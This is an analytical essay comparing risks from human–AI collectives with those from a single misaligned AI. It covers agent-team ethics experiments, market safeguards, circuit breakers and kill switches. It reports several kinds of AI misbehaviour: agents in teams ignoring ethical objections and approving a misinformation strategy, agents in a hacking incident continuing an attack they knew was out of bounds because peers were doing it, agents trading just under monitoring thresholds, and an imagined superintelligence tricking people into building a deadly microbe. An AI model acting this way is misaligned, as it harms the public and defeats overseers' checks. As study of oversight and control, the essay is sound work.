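The counterfactual test is only useful if "aligned" has a definite meaning. If we called every AI that contributed to a harmful outcome misaligned, no danger could pass the test. Großmann objects that misalignment would then explain every failure, and thinks we should decide what an AI ought to do before we see the results, much as courts judge negligence by what someone could have known at the time. For example, if an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, its makers would probably have been delighted. If transformers did severe harm decades later, that would not show the AI had been misaligned.

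Alignment is also a matter of degree. If the twenty-person firm's agents each did what the firm wanted 99.99 per cent of the time, they would sound aligned, but about ten of their 96,000 daily repairs would still go against the firm's wishes. If one of these led to a disaster, people could reasonably disagree about whether to blame the agent or the system that let its mistake spread.

### Aligned parts, harmful whole

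The parts of a system and the system as a whole can each be aligned or misaligned, which gives four cases.

| | The whole does what people want | The whole does harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Every part is aligned** | The firm's agents repair flaws, and its customers' websites stay online | In the flash crash, trading programs follow their instructions and prices collapse |
| **Some part is misaligned** | An agent conceals its failed repairs, but the agents that check its work find them | An agent with goals of its own takes over the firm's computers and directs the other agents |

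The usual account of AI risk belongs at the bottom right, and the danger specific to a composite belongs at the top right. The flash crash illustrates that danger, but the programs involved were too simple to have anything like a conscience. Agents trained to behave ethically might restrain each other.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested this by giving 12 business problems to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. In ten, the agents acted as consultants on problems that real companies had allegedly broken the law to solve, such as increasing a bank's profits from lending. In the other two, the agents wrote software to recommend news articles or decide which hospital patients to treat.

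With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents at the business goals and worse on ethics. The researchers scored the consultants' ethics from 1 to 7, based on the principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow, and single agents scored 2.9 points higher. Part of this gap was because single agents refused the job more often, but the gap was still 2.3 points when refusals were excluded.

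The teams' records suggest why. A manager divided up the work, and agents with narrow tasks, such as making financial projections, did not think about ethics. Some agents with broader roles raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In the news task, one agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another for approval. The second agent approved the strategy despite having written a more balanced program itself.

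The effect varies by model and task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared in the consulting and hospital tasks but stayed the same in the news task. GPT models mostly showed no gap, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly even on its own. So better training of individual agents only sometimes carries over to a team.

The experiment also doesn't quite match the counterfactual test, because it measured the consultants against their developer's principles rather than their client's wishes. A client who wanted higher profits got a better plan from the team. Großmann acknowledges that no study of this kind has shown that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

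Simpler experiments that Großmann cites show more clearly that a group's behavior depends on how its members interact, as well as on the members themselves. In one, agents counted as aligned if they followed their own default opinion, but pressure to conform pushed whole populations to the opposite one. In another, changing the order in which agents interacted substantially changed the group's decision, although the models and their instructions stayed the same.

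### How the two threats compare

| | Single misaligned AI | Human–AI composite |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of the goal** | The training of one system | A target, a voting procedure or competition, and there may be no goal at all |
| **Speed** | Sudden or slow | Sudden or slow |
| **Warning signs** | Lies, concealed work, attempts to escape | Growing dependence, and approval of work that nobody can check |
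| **Who would resist** | Almost anyone who recognised the threat | Mostly the people who lose by it |
| **What to switch off** | The system and any copies | Often nothing except services that people rely on |

Speed is a poor way to distinguish a dangerous collective from a single misaligned AI. Most of the stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* take years, but Critch also tells a fast one, in which automated organisations trade in a new digital currency. Within five months they have deals with almost every major company, and early in the second year they begin to cover the Earth with factories. A single misaligned AI could also attack within hours or only after behaving well for a decade.

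The warning signs differ more, because a misaligned AI would have a reason to hide its plans and people might catch it lying, while a composite need not hide anything. A composite's failures can also look like success. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warns that when similar agents all make the same mistake, a person monitoring them may see only that several agents checked the work and agreed. In Critch's fast story, the public sees free houses and falling prices and concludes that humanity has been very lucky.

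### Nothing to repair

Looking for the part that failed, as investigators do after most accidents, may not work when a group causes the accident. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of AI agents that share a reserve of energy, explains why. A withdrawal can meet one agent's needs, but similar withdrawals by several agents can empty the reserve.

Suppose a reserve holds 100 units and gains 10 a day, and 12 agents each take one unit a day. The reserve shrinks by 2 units a day and runs out after 50 days. Removing any two agents would save it, but there is no reason to blame any particular pair. An inspector who tested each agent alone would see one unit a day taken from a reserve that gains 10, and would pass all 12 agents.

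This is probably the best argument that the composite is a different risk, but it holds only if aligned agents can't solve the problem by talking to each other. All 12 users would rather have slightly less energy than none, so their agents could agree to take five-sixths of a unit each. The agreement would fail if some agents couldn't trust the others to keep it, or if each user insisted that somebody else take less. Nobody knows whether more capable agents would find such agreements easier to reach or just get better at holding out for more.

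The other main argument is that a composite's members may defend it. In one of Critch's stories, some people ask their government to shut down the automated companies, but doing so would require a civil war against the companies "and the people depending on them to survive". In the fast story, homeowners who might have called for regulation receive free cars, yachts and sometimes new houses.

A single misaligned AI could bribe people too, but it would have to do so deliberately, whereas ordinary commerce can create the same loyalty without anyone planning it. If a regulator tried to close the twenty-person firm, many of the objectors would be customers who had dismissed their own security staff. This argument assumes that people come to depend on the system before they recognise the harm, and that enough of them benefit. If most people gained little, fewer would defend the system against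 a government, although those who did might be rich.

Critch recommends reducing the competition that drives the process, but also giving all agents a strong preference against pushing people aside, which would involve work on individual AI systems. If that preference would help, a measure against misaligned AI would also reduce this danger, so the danger would only partly pass the remedy test.

### If the mixed stage is short

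A human–AI composite may matter only briefly if people soon stop contributing. Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'* quotes Dario Amodei's prediction that the period when mixed teams do best may be "very brief" in software engineering. Amodei pointed to chess as a precedent. On this view, planning for a mixed superintelligence is of little use because people will have stopped contributing by the time one could form.

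This argument makes the two risks the same only if people leave the group once they stop improving its work, and what remains behaves like a single AI. Neither seems guaranteed. Shareholders, ministers and customers can shape what a group does without making it smarter. A group made up only of AI agents could still do something none of its members intended, as the teams of consultants did. The argument is stronger against claims about what people add to such groups than against the worry that a group can be unsafe even when each member is safe.

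### People with narrow AI

A short stage could also be long enough for a catastrophe. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, argues that people with narrow AI will be able to destroy civilisation before any superintelligence can. He calls such software a "savant" because it far outperforms people, but only in one or a few fields. Examples include pocket calculators and programs that predict the shapes of proteins.

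Sotos separates the intelligence that makes decisions from the tools it uses to affect the world. Even a very ordinary intelligence can do enormous damage with the right tools, and any intelligence is harmless if it has no tools, not even words. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he controlled the Soviet security services. Sotos remarks that in Switzerland he could not have killed a million people in two years. Sotos worries most about the tools of biotechnology, because many people can use them and they don't require heavy industry.

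Suppose that N people are each able to end civilisation, and that each has a small probability P of doing so in any year. If they act independently, the median time that civilisation survives is roughly

years = 0.69 / (N × P).

If 3,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, the median time until one of them does is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same chance shortens this by only 28 days. With 30,000 people, the median is 23 years, and adding the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours. If people already had a 99 per cent chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, a superintelligence could add at most one percentage point to that risk, however dangerous it was.

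The result depends heavily on the assumption that a superintelligence would be about as dangerous as one person. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, which would make it as dangerous as 50,000 people. Sotos thinks a world with 50,000 such people is more likely than murderous software and would come sooner. But if there were still only 3,000 of them, this superintelligence would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. If there were 180,000, Sotos's rough count of people with advanced knowledge of genetic techniques, it would cut the median from just under four years to three.

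All these figures rest on guesses. If 180,000 people each had a one-in-a-million chance a year of destroying civilisation, it would have had about a 40 per cent chance of surviving the five years since the paper came out. Its survival is therefore only weak evidence that the guesses were too high.

Sotos also argues that savants must come first, because a superintelligence would need their abilities. But a general system could acquire many abilities at about the same time, without a separate savant for each. The leading AI systems of 2026 are general ones that write software, prove theorems and help with biology, so the order is less certain than it looked in 2021.

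A savant that helps a murderer is perfectly aligned with its user, so the danger passes the counterfactual test, and making AI more obedient would not reduce it. But the murderer intends the result, which makes it different from a catastrophe that no member of the group wants. Passing the tests can show that a danger differs from that of a misaligned AI, but the danger may still be a very old one.

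Sotos's preferred remedy is to limit what dangerous tools can do, which helps no matter who is trying to use them. Even a superintelligence would have to wait for physical things that did not yet exist, such as billions of doses of a disease, and people might stop it in the meantime. Such limits would also restrain a composite that intended no harm, so for this remedy it may not matter much which kind of risk it is.

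### Whether the people in charge are to blame

If a few people use AI to take everyone else's power, the human-AI collective is mainly their tool. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes the slow loss of human influence as a useful way of looking at known risks rather than an important separate risk. Its reason is that a few people will probably keep power unless AI is misaligned.

This argument is strongest where somebody gets what they want, and weaker where everybody in charge dislikes the result. Suppose the owners of rival firms all tell their agents to stop asking for approval, only because their competitors have. They would all prefer to require approval again, but none can do so alone without falling behind.

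Whether the agents in this case are misaligned depends on how much we expect of them. They obeyed their owners, but an AI that keeps its owner satisfied from day to day while leading the firm to an outcome the owner would hate is close to a standard example of misalignment. If alignment requires agents to warn their owners of such outcomes, better alignment would help, but it would not be enough if each owner heard the warning and carried on because the others had.

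*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that one version of the risk would be distinct, in which AI systems are aligned enough not to seek power but not enough to serve people's interests fully. It doubts that this could last, because people would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If those systems were helpful enough, they would make their successors more helpful still. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of AI that seeks power. But they might instead do only what earned a good score, without making progress on alignment, so the argument assumes that people could tell real progress from work that merely looked good.

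### An old problem at a new speed

States and companies already outperform any individual, outlive people and sometimes kill on an enormous scale. *What's the Difference between the AI Threat and the Multinational Mega Corporation?*, an online post, argues that the main difference between them and a dangerous AI is "not of kind but of quantity". If so, a composite would be another badly run organisation, and people could draw on centuries of experience with courts, unions and regulators to deal with it.

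Replies to the post give three reasons why existing organisations are less dangerous: they need people and so have no incentive to get rid of them, they contain factions that often fail to cooperate, and rival organisations keep them in check. A composite that still needed its staff and had strong rivals would share these protections. One that replaced most of its staff with copies of a single model would lose the protection of needing people, and perhaps much of the protection that comes from internal factions. Rivalry can limit an organisation's power while also pushing it to automate.

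A related view treats AI as a normal technology, whose effects always pass through people and institutions. Großmann agrees that they do, but replies that institutions adapt to new abilities and incentives, and can create new risks in doing so. For example, the planning office might have an AI read its 5,000 letters, and residents' assistants would then learn to write for that AI.

The comparison with ordinary organisations also assumes that people will have time to correct mistakes, but a large enough difference in speed can matter as much as a difference in kind. If a regulator takes a day to respond, a problem that doubles every week grows by about 10 per cent in that time, while one that doubles every hour could become nearly 17 million times larger.

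### Accomplices and bad company

A misaligned AI might also need a composite to carry out its plans. Sotos recounts a scenario from Bostrom in which a superintelligence designs a microbe to destroy humanity, then recruits or tricks people into obtaining the supplies and making it. From outside, this would look like a group of people and AI doing something that most of its members did not intend. But the goal would be the AI's. Removing that AI early enough would leave the others with no reason to continue, and aligning it would have prevented the plan.

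A group can also influence how an individual agent behaves. Großmann describes METR's investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents recognised that an attack was outside what people had intended, but continued to take part. One noted that the task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue". METR called this a misalignment incident, and the agent did recognise that it was acting out of bounds. But it gave the other agents' behaviour as a reason, and might have stopped if it had been alone.

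Cases like these are hard to assign to just one of the two risks. But the risks can still be distinct, since the flash crash had neither a ringleader nor a program that knew it was doing wrong.

### Whether people make a group safer

Human members might make a composite safer than AI alone, because they have to live in the world it creates and can refuse to help. Sotos rejects this as a safeguard, arguing that we should always plan for the worst a person might do, because even brilliant people can be malicious or become ill.

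The disagreement depends largely on how many people it takes to carry out an action. Suppose each of twenty members has a 1 per cent chance of agreeing to something terrible, independently of the others. If any one of them can do it alone, the chance that someone will is 18 per cent. If all twenty have to agree, the chance is practically zero. Sotos is thinking of tools that one person could use, so the risk rises with the number of people. A group that can act only with its members' consent becomes safer as it grows, unless it can work around those who refuse, as the teams of consultants did.

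Refusal also requires someone to recognise that something is wrong. Critch describes a war between two countries that have promised to answer any attack with annihilation. In one version, a faulty detection system retaliates automatically. In another, the system falsely reports an attack to the people responsible for retaliating, who then do so, and everybody dies in both versions. But in 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose computers reported incoming American missiles, decided that the report was a false alarm, partly because it showed so few missiles.

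## How a mixed system could be detected, governed and stopped

A dangerous group of people and AI agents could be harder to detect than the missile attack Stanislav Petrov was watching for. His satellites could look for a launch and a flight path, but such a group might have no starting date or headquarters, and each of its members might look ordinary. Tomašev and colleagues, who think general intelligence could first appear as a patchwork of agents, warn that there might be no clear moment when it arrives. They propose watching for three signs. In the agent markets they want, a tamper-proof log would record most of the data needed to do this, but today different companies hold different pieces of it.

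| Sign | Data needed | Who has the data now |
|---|---|---|
| A network routinely solves tasks that none of its agents can solve alone | Results on the same tasks for the network and for each agent | Firms have their networks' results, and model suppliers can test single agents |
| New collaborations produce new abilities at a growing rate | A dated record of which agents worked together and what they achieved | Each firm, for its own agents |
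| Some agents form a stable, dense cluster | Who exchanges messages with whom, how much and for how long | Firms, model suppliers and cloud companies, each for its own part |

Testing whether a network can do more than its agents requires a fair comparison. If the twenty-person firm's 4,000 agents translate a large program in an hour and a single agent can't, the network may have succeeded only because it had 4,000 times as much working time, so the single agent should get 4,000 hours before anyone concludes that it lacks the ability. Testing every group is also impractical. A firm with 20 kinds of agent could combine them in more than a million ways, and testers can't copy the staff or ask them to repeat the same week for each combination, but a test without the staff would miss whatever they add.

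The rate of new abilities is ambiguous too. Suppose 1,000 new pairings of agents produce five new abilities in January and 40 in June. The network may be getting better at combining its members, or a supplier may have released a better model in May. If someone had recorded January's pairings, rerunning them with the new model would help to separate the two explanations.

Clusters are probably the easiest sign to look for, because finding them takes only a record of who contacts whom, not the messages themselves. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so if 40 of those pairs are in contact every day for months, the ten are working very closely. A payroll department may work just as closely, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for clusters that also gather resources and suddenly get better at solving problems. Agents are still hard to follow, because a firm can delete them, copy them or let them create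 helpers, and a cluster could last a year even if no agent in it lasted a day. In a mixed group, the two people who hold the cluster together may talk in person, and the logs would miss those conversations.

A regulator could pool the records, but they would contain the trade secrets of every firm involved, and pooling takes time. In 2012, two years after the flash crash, US regulators required the stock exchanges to create a single record of every order. Brokers did not start reporting to it until 2020. Over those eight years, a supplier that replaced its model every six months would have used sixteen models.

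All of these signs measure ability rather than danger. A network can do harm without being unusually able, and a society could slowly hand its decisions to AI without any cluster showing these signs.

### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade in special markets with four layers of defence: the design of the market, the safety of each agent, monitoring and regulation. No layer has to be perfect if the layers fail for different reasons. If each missed a tenth of dangerous events, independently of the others, only one event in 10,000 would get past all four. If every layer relied on the same AI model and missed the same events as a result, as many as one in ten could get through.

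A central measure in market design is insulation. Agents would reach the outside world only through monitored gateways, and a person would approve their code, payments and messages before these affected real systems. But customers pay agents for what they do outside the market, so every gateway that makes the market useful can also let harm out. The paper concedes that a highly capable system could send people more requests than they could check, as the twenty-person firm's agents already do.

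A charge on harmful side effects would need less human labour. If agents share a database and one of them fills it with near-copies of existing entries, searches become less accurate and more expensive for the others. Under the proposal, software would compare each new entry with the old ones and charge a high fee for an entry that was 95 per cent redundant and a low fee for one that was new and verifiable. This works where somebody can put a price on the harm, which is much harder for harms such as a small contribution to a crash.

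To make each agent safer, the market would admit only agents certified to resist manipulation, and would retest them as the tests improved. Checks take time and money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones unless customers paid extra for the certificate. A more basic weakness is that each certificate covers one agent rather than the group, so all 12 of the agents that emptied the shared energy reserve would have earned one.

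Monitoring software would track warning signs, such as a sudden burst of transactions between agents. Automatic circuit breakers could then respond in steps, from imposing higher fees or slower connections on a few agents to pausing all non-essential activity. But agents can learn where the limit is. If the breakers tripped at 1,000 transactions a minute, an agent that profited from trading might stay at 990. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the limits secret and change them, much as financial auditors don't announce what they will look at. An honest firm then couldn't be sure how to stay within the rules, and would struggle to challenge a pause that had cost it a week's income.

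Regulation would settle who is liable for harm. The paper's model is corporate law, which can hold a firm liable as a single body without first finding the employee at fault. This works for the twenty-person firm, but much less well for a hundred firms whose agents happened to be working together that week, because the hundred have no common legal existence and a court would have to divide the blame among them. Enforcement would also need central controls, such as a register of agents and the power to pause them. A company, a government or the network itself might take over those controls, and could then disable the safeguards or use them as a weapon.

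Tomašev and colleagues argue that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful AI, because rules can apply to the messages agents send each other, whereas the thinking inside one model is opaque. This is plausible for agents inside a market that enforces such rules. However, nothing yet requires agents to join one, and shared technical standards already let them deal with each other directly. The paper also acknowledges that many of the measures it proposes are not yet fully developed.

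### Courtrooms for software

Evans and colleagues propose governing AI agents through institutions, an approach they call institutional alignment. Models are usually aligned by having people rate their answers and then training the models to make highly rated answers more likely. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. Human societies also use institutions, so they don't rely on everyone having good parents. A courtroom, for example, works because the judge, the lawyers and the jury have defined roles, whoever fills them. Institutional alignment would give AI agents similar roles and have the AI systems of different institutions check each other.

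In one of their examples, a labour department's AI audits a company's hiring software for discrimination. In another, the courts' AI checks whether a government AI's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. They contrast these with a financial regulator that sends business graduates with spreadsheets to catch collusion between AI-assisted traders. They have a point, since people without AI could not inspect most of what the twenty-person firm does in a day.

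One simple safeguard inside a firm would be to stop agents from approving their own work. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes three separate branches, one to set the terms of a job, one to carry it out and one to judge the result before anyone can use it. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, which has a financial interest in the proposal because its version of the system runs on its own crypto token. Separating roles also guarantees little by itself, since one agent approved another's misinformation strategy in the experiments by Shen and colleagues.

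Evans and colleagues appeal to the founders of the United States, who held that power must check power. But James Madison expected this to work because officials were ambitious and would defend the institution their personal standing depended on. An AI auditor has no career to protect, so somebody would have to train it to resist pressure from the body it audits. Its trainers would then hold much of the power that the arrangement was supposed to divide.

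The institutions that do the checking may also come to depend on AI. A labour department might begin by using AI to help its inspectors and, ten years later, employ nobody who could do an inspection without it. If the department's model and the company's model both missed the same problem, the audit would miss it too. Checks between institutions also work best when only one of them is failing. If AI made every institution less dependent on people, they could all hold each other to the rules while serving people less and less.

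A department could detect some of these failures by testing its own AI auditor. Each year it might plant 50 hiring programs that it knows are biased among those the AI checks. If the AI caught 48 in the first year and 30 in the third, officials would know that something had gone wrong, even if they didn't know how the AI worked. But people who still know the subject would have to think of biases that the AI's makers overlooked. Evans and colleagues want people to keep working in these institutions alongside AI, but their essay offers no evidence on whether those people would keep enough skill and authority to matter.

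### Thirty-five seconds

Stopping an AI is easiest when one company owns everything involved. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system, announced in November 2026, that tracks jobs across the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works. Whenever a job requests more output from the model, software checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if somebody has marked the job as stopped. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. If the control system breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software rejects all requests until the system is working again. The system covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, while the company's public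 services have a separate set-up with its own way to take models offline.

A network with many owners has no such list of jobs. Tomašev and colleagues say that stopping a collective would require tracking every task one agent had passed to another. If an agent hands parts of a job to three others, each of those hands parts to three more, and so on for five rounds, 364 agents end up working on it. A stop order has to follow the records of who passed work to whom. If 5 per cent of the records are missing, about 75 agents will keep working, because each missing record hides every agent further down that chain. Any of the 75 might then hand the work out again.

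If most agents run on models rented from a few companies, those companies might be able to stop these agents by refusing their requests, no matter who owns them. But this would not stop owners who run downloaded models on their own computers. It could also cut off every innocent customer, unless the companies could tell which agents were dangerous.

A network is also harder to stop when essential services depend on it. When OpenAI halts a research job, it loses little except time, but halting a network that hospitals use to manage their drugs, beds and staff could kill patients. Suppose a day's halt would kill 200 people but would certainly prevent a failure that would otherwise kill 100,000. The halt then saves lives on average only if the chance of that failure is above 1 in 500. If the hospitals became so dependent that a halt would kill 2,000 people, the chance would have to be above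 1 in 50. The more people depend on a network, the stronger the evidence needed to justify stopping it, and strong evidence is hard to get from three ambiguous signs.

The 35 seconds also begin only when someone has decided to stop a job. If thirty owners in ten countries have to agree, most of the delay will come before that decision. Preparation could shorten this delay. Tomašev and colleagues want pauses that spare essential activity and procedures for restarting safely after a mistaken halt, which should make people readier to order one. A hospital that regularly practised working without its AI would lose less when the AI stopped.

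The audits that American AI companies agreed to in 2026 deal with each company separately. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. The companies accepted deadlines in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and have minimum standards for its safety controls by 31 January. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The controls should ensure that models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

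Audits like these might well catch a model that was breaking into computers. But if the twenty-person firm's agents ran on three companies' models, each auditor would be responsible for only one company's models, and the firm itself has signed no commitments. An auditor could choose to test a company's models in teams with its rivals' models, but none of the published commitments requires it.

### Joining instead of stopping

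People who can't reliably stop such a system might prefer to become part of it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called this "the merge" in 2017. The early 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Humanity's Next Leap* quotes his guess that people will either merge successfully or serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

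The essay argues that enhancing our brains is probably the only way to keep up with everything AI will produce. It suggests this might be possible without surgery, for example with earphones that pick up electrical signals from the brain. An AI might then turn a half-formed idea into a finished essay in seconds.

A closer link would probably help people check more of what AI does. If the firm's staff could check a repair in one minute instead of five, they could check 9,600 a day, or 10 per cent of all repairs. To check them all, they would have only six seconds for each, and at that speed it is unclear how much of the checking the person would be doing.

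Loss of independence is a bigger problem. People are useful as a check on AI because they make different mistakes and can refuse to cooperate with it. The essay describes a hypothetical AI that can state its users' wishes better than they can, and notes that some devices already stimulate the brain as well as reading it. Users of such a device might find it hard to tell which wishes were originally theirs. The essay also warns that people may be unable to opt out, and that markets alone probably would not protect that choice. If so, merging would spread through the same competition that already pushes firms to act without waiting for people, and would create the kind of composite it was supposed to make safe.

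Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, would rather connect people to each other. In what Rosenberg calls a human swarm, members answer a question together in real time by pulling a marker on a screen towards the answer they prefer, while software tracks how strongly each pulls. The idea comes from how honey bees choose a nest site. Rosenberg argues that a superintelligence made of people would keep human values. In 2016 a swarm of 20 people named the first four horses in the Kentucky Derby in the right order, at odds of 540 to 1. However, one win is little evidence of how often swarms are wrong. Rosenberg's company, Unanimous AI, sells the software, and much of the evidence comes from its own studies. A group of people can also do something its members don't want, as Ana and Ben's group did when it launched a product that both of them opposed.

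A more modest idea is to make ordinary groups better at noticing and handling trouble. In *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yang and Sandberg (2023) argue that better collective intelligence would help humanity cope with many kinds of risk, including ones it can't foresee, by improving prediction and adaptation. In one study, a betting market on disease rates predicted epidemics more accurately than past trends did. In a competition to find ten weather balloons in the United States, the winning team took less than nine hours because it rewarded people for recruiting others as well as for searching. Groups can also remember dangers for longer than any member lives, as in Japan, where old stones carry warnings about tsunamis.

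These successes depend on conditions that AI could easily undermine. Yang and Sandberg conclude that groups do best when their members know different things, have similar amounts of influence and don't copy each other. Forecasters who all consult the same chatbot would soon know much the same things. Yang and Sandberg mention a proposal to reward people who are right when most others are wrong, which might preserve some variety.

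They leave open how to design groups of people and AI, and whether findings from routine tasks such as brainstorming apply in an emergency. The balloon hunters also knew what a balloon looks like, but people searching for a dangerous mixed system would not know what to look for.

Yang and Sandberg see particular promise in committed minorities, such as the scientists who kept warning about damage to the ozone layer until governments acted. In one experiment they cite, a minority that never changed its mind could win over a whole group once it made up about 25 per cent of the members. AI makes such minorities very easy to create. Seven AI agents instructed never to give way would reach that share if they joined a group of twenty people.
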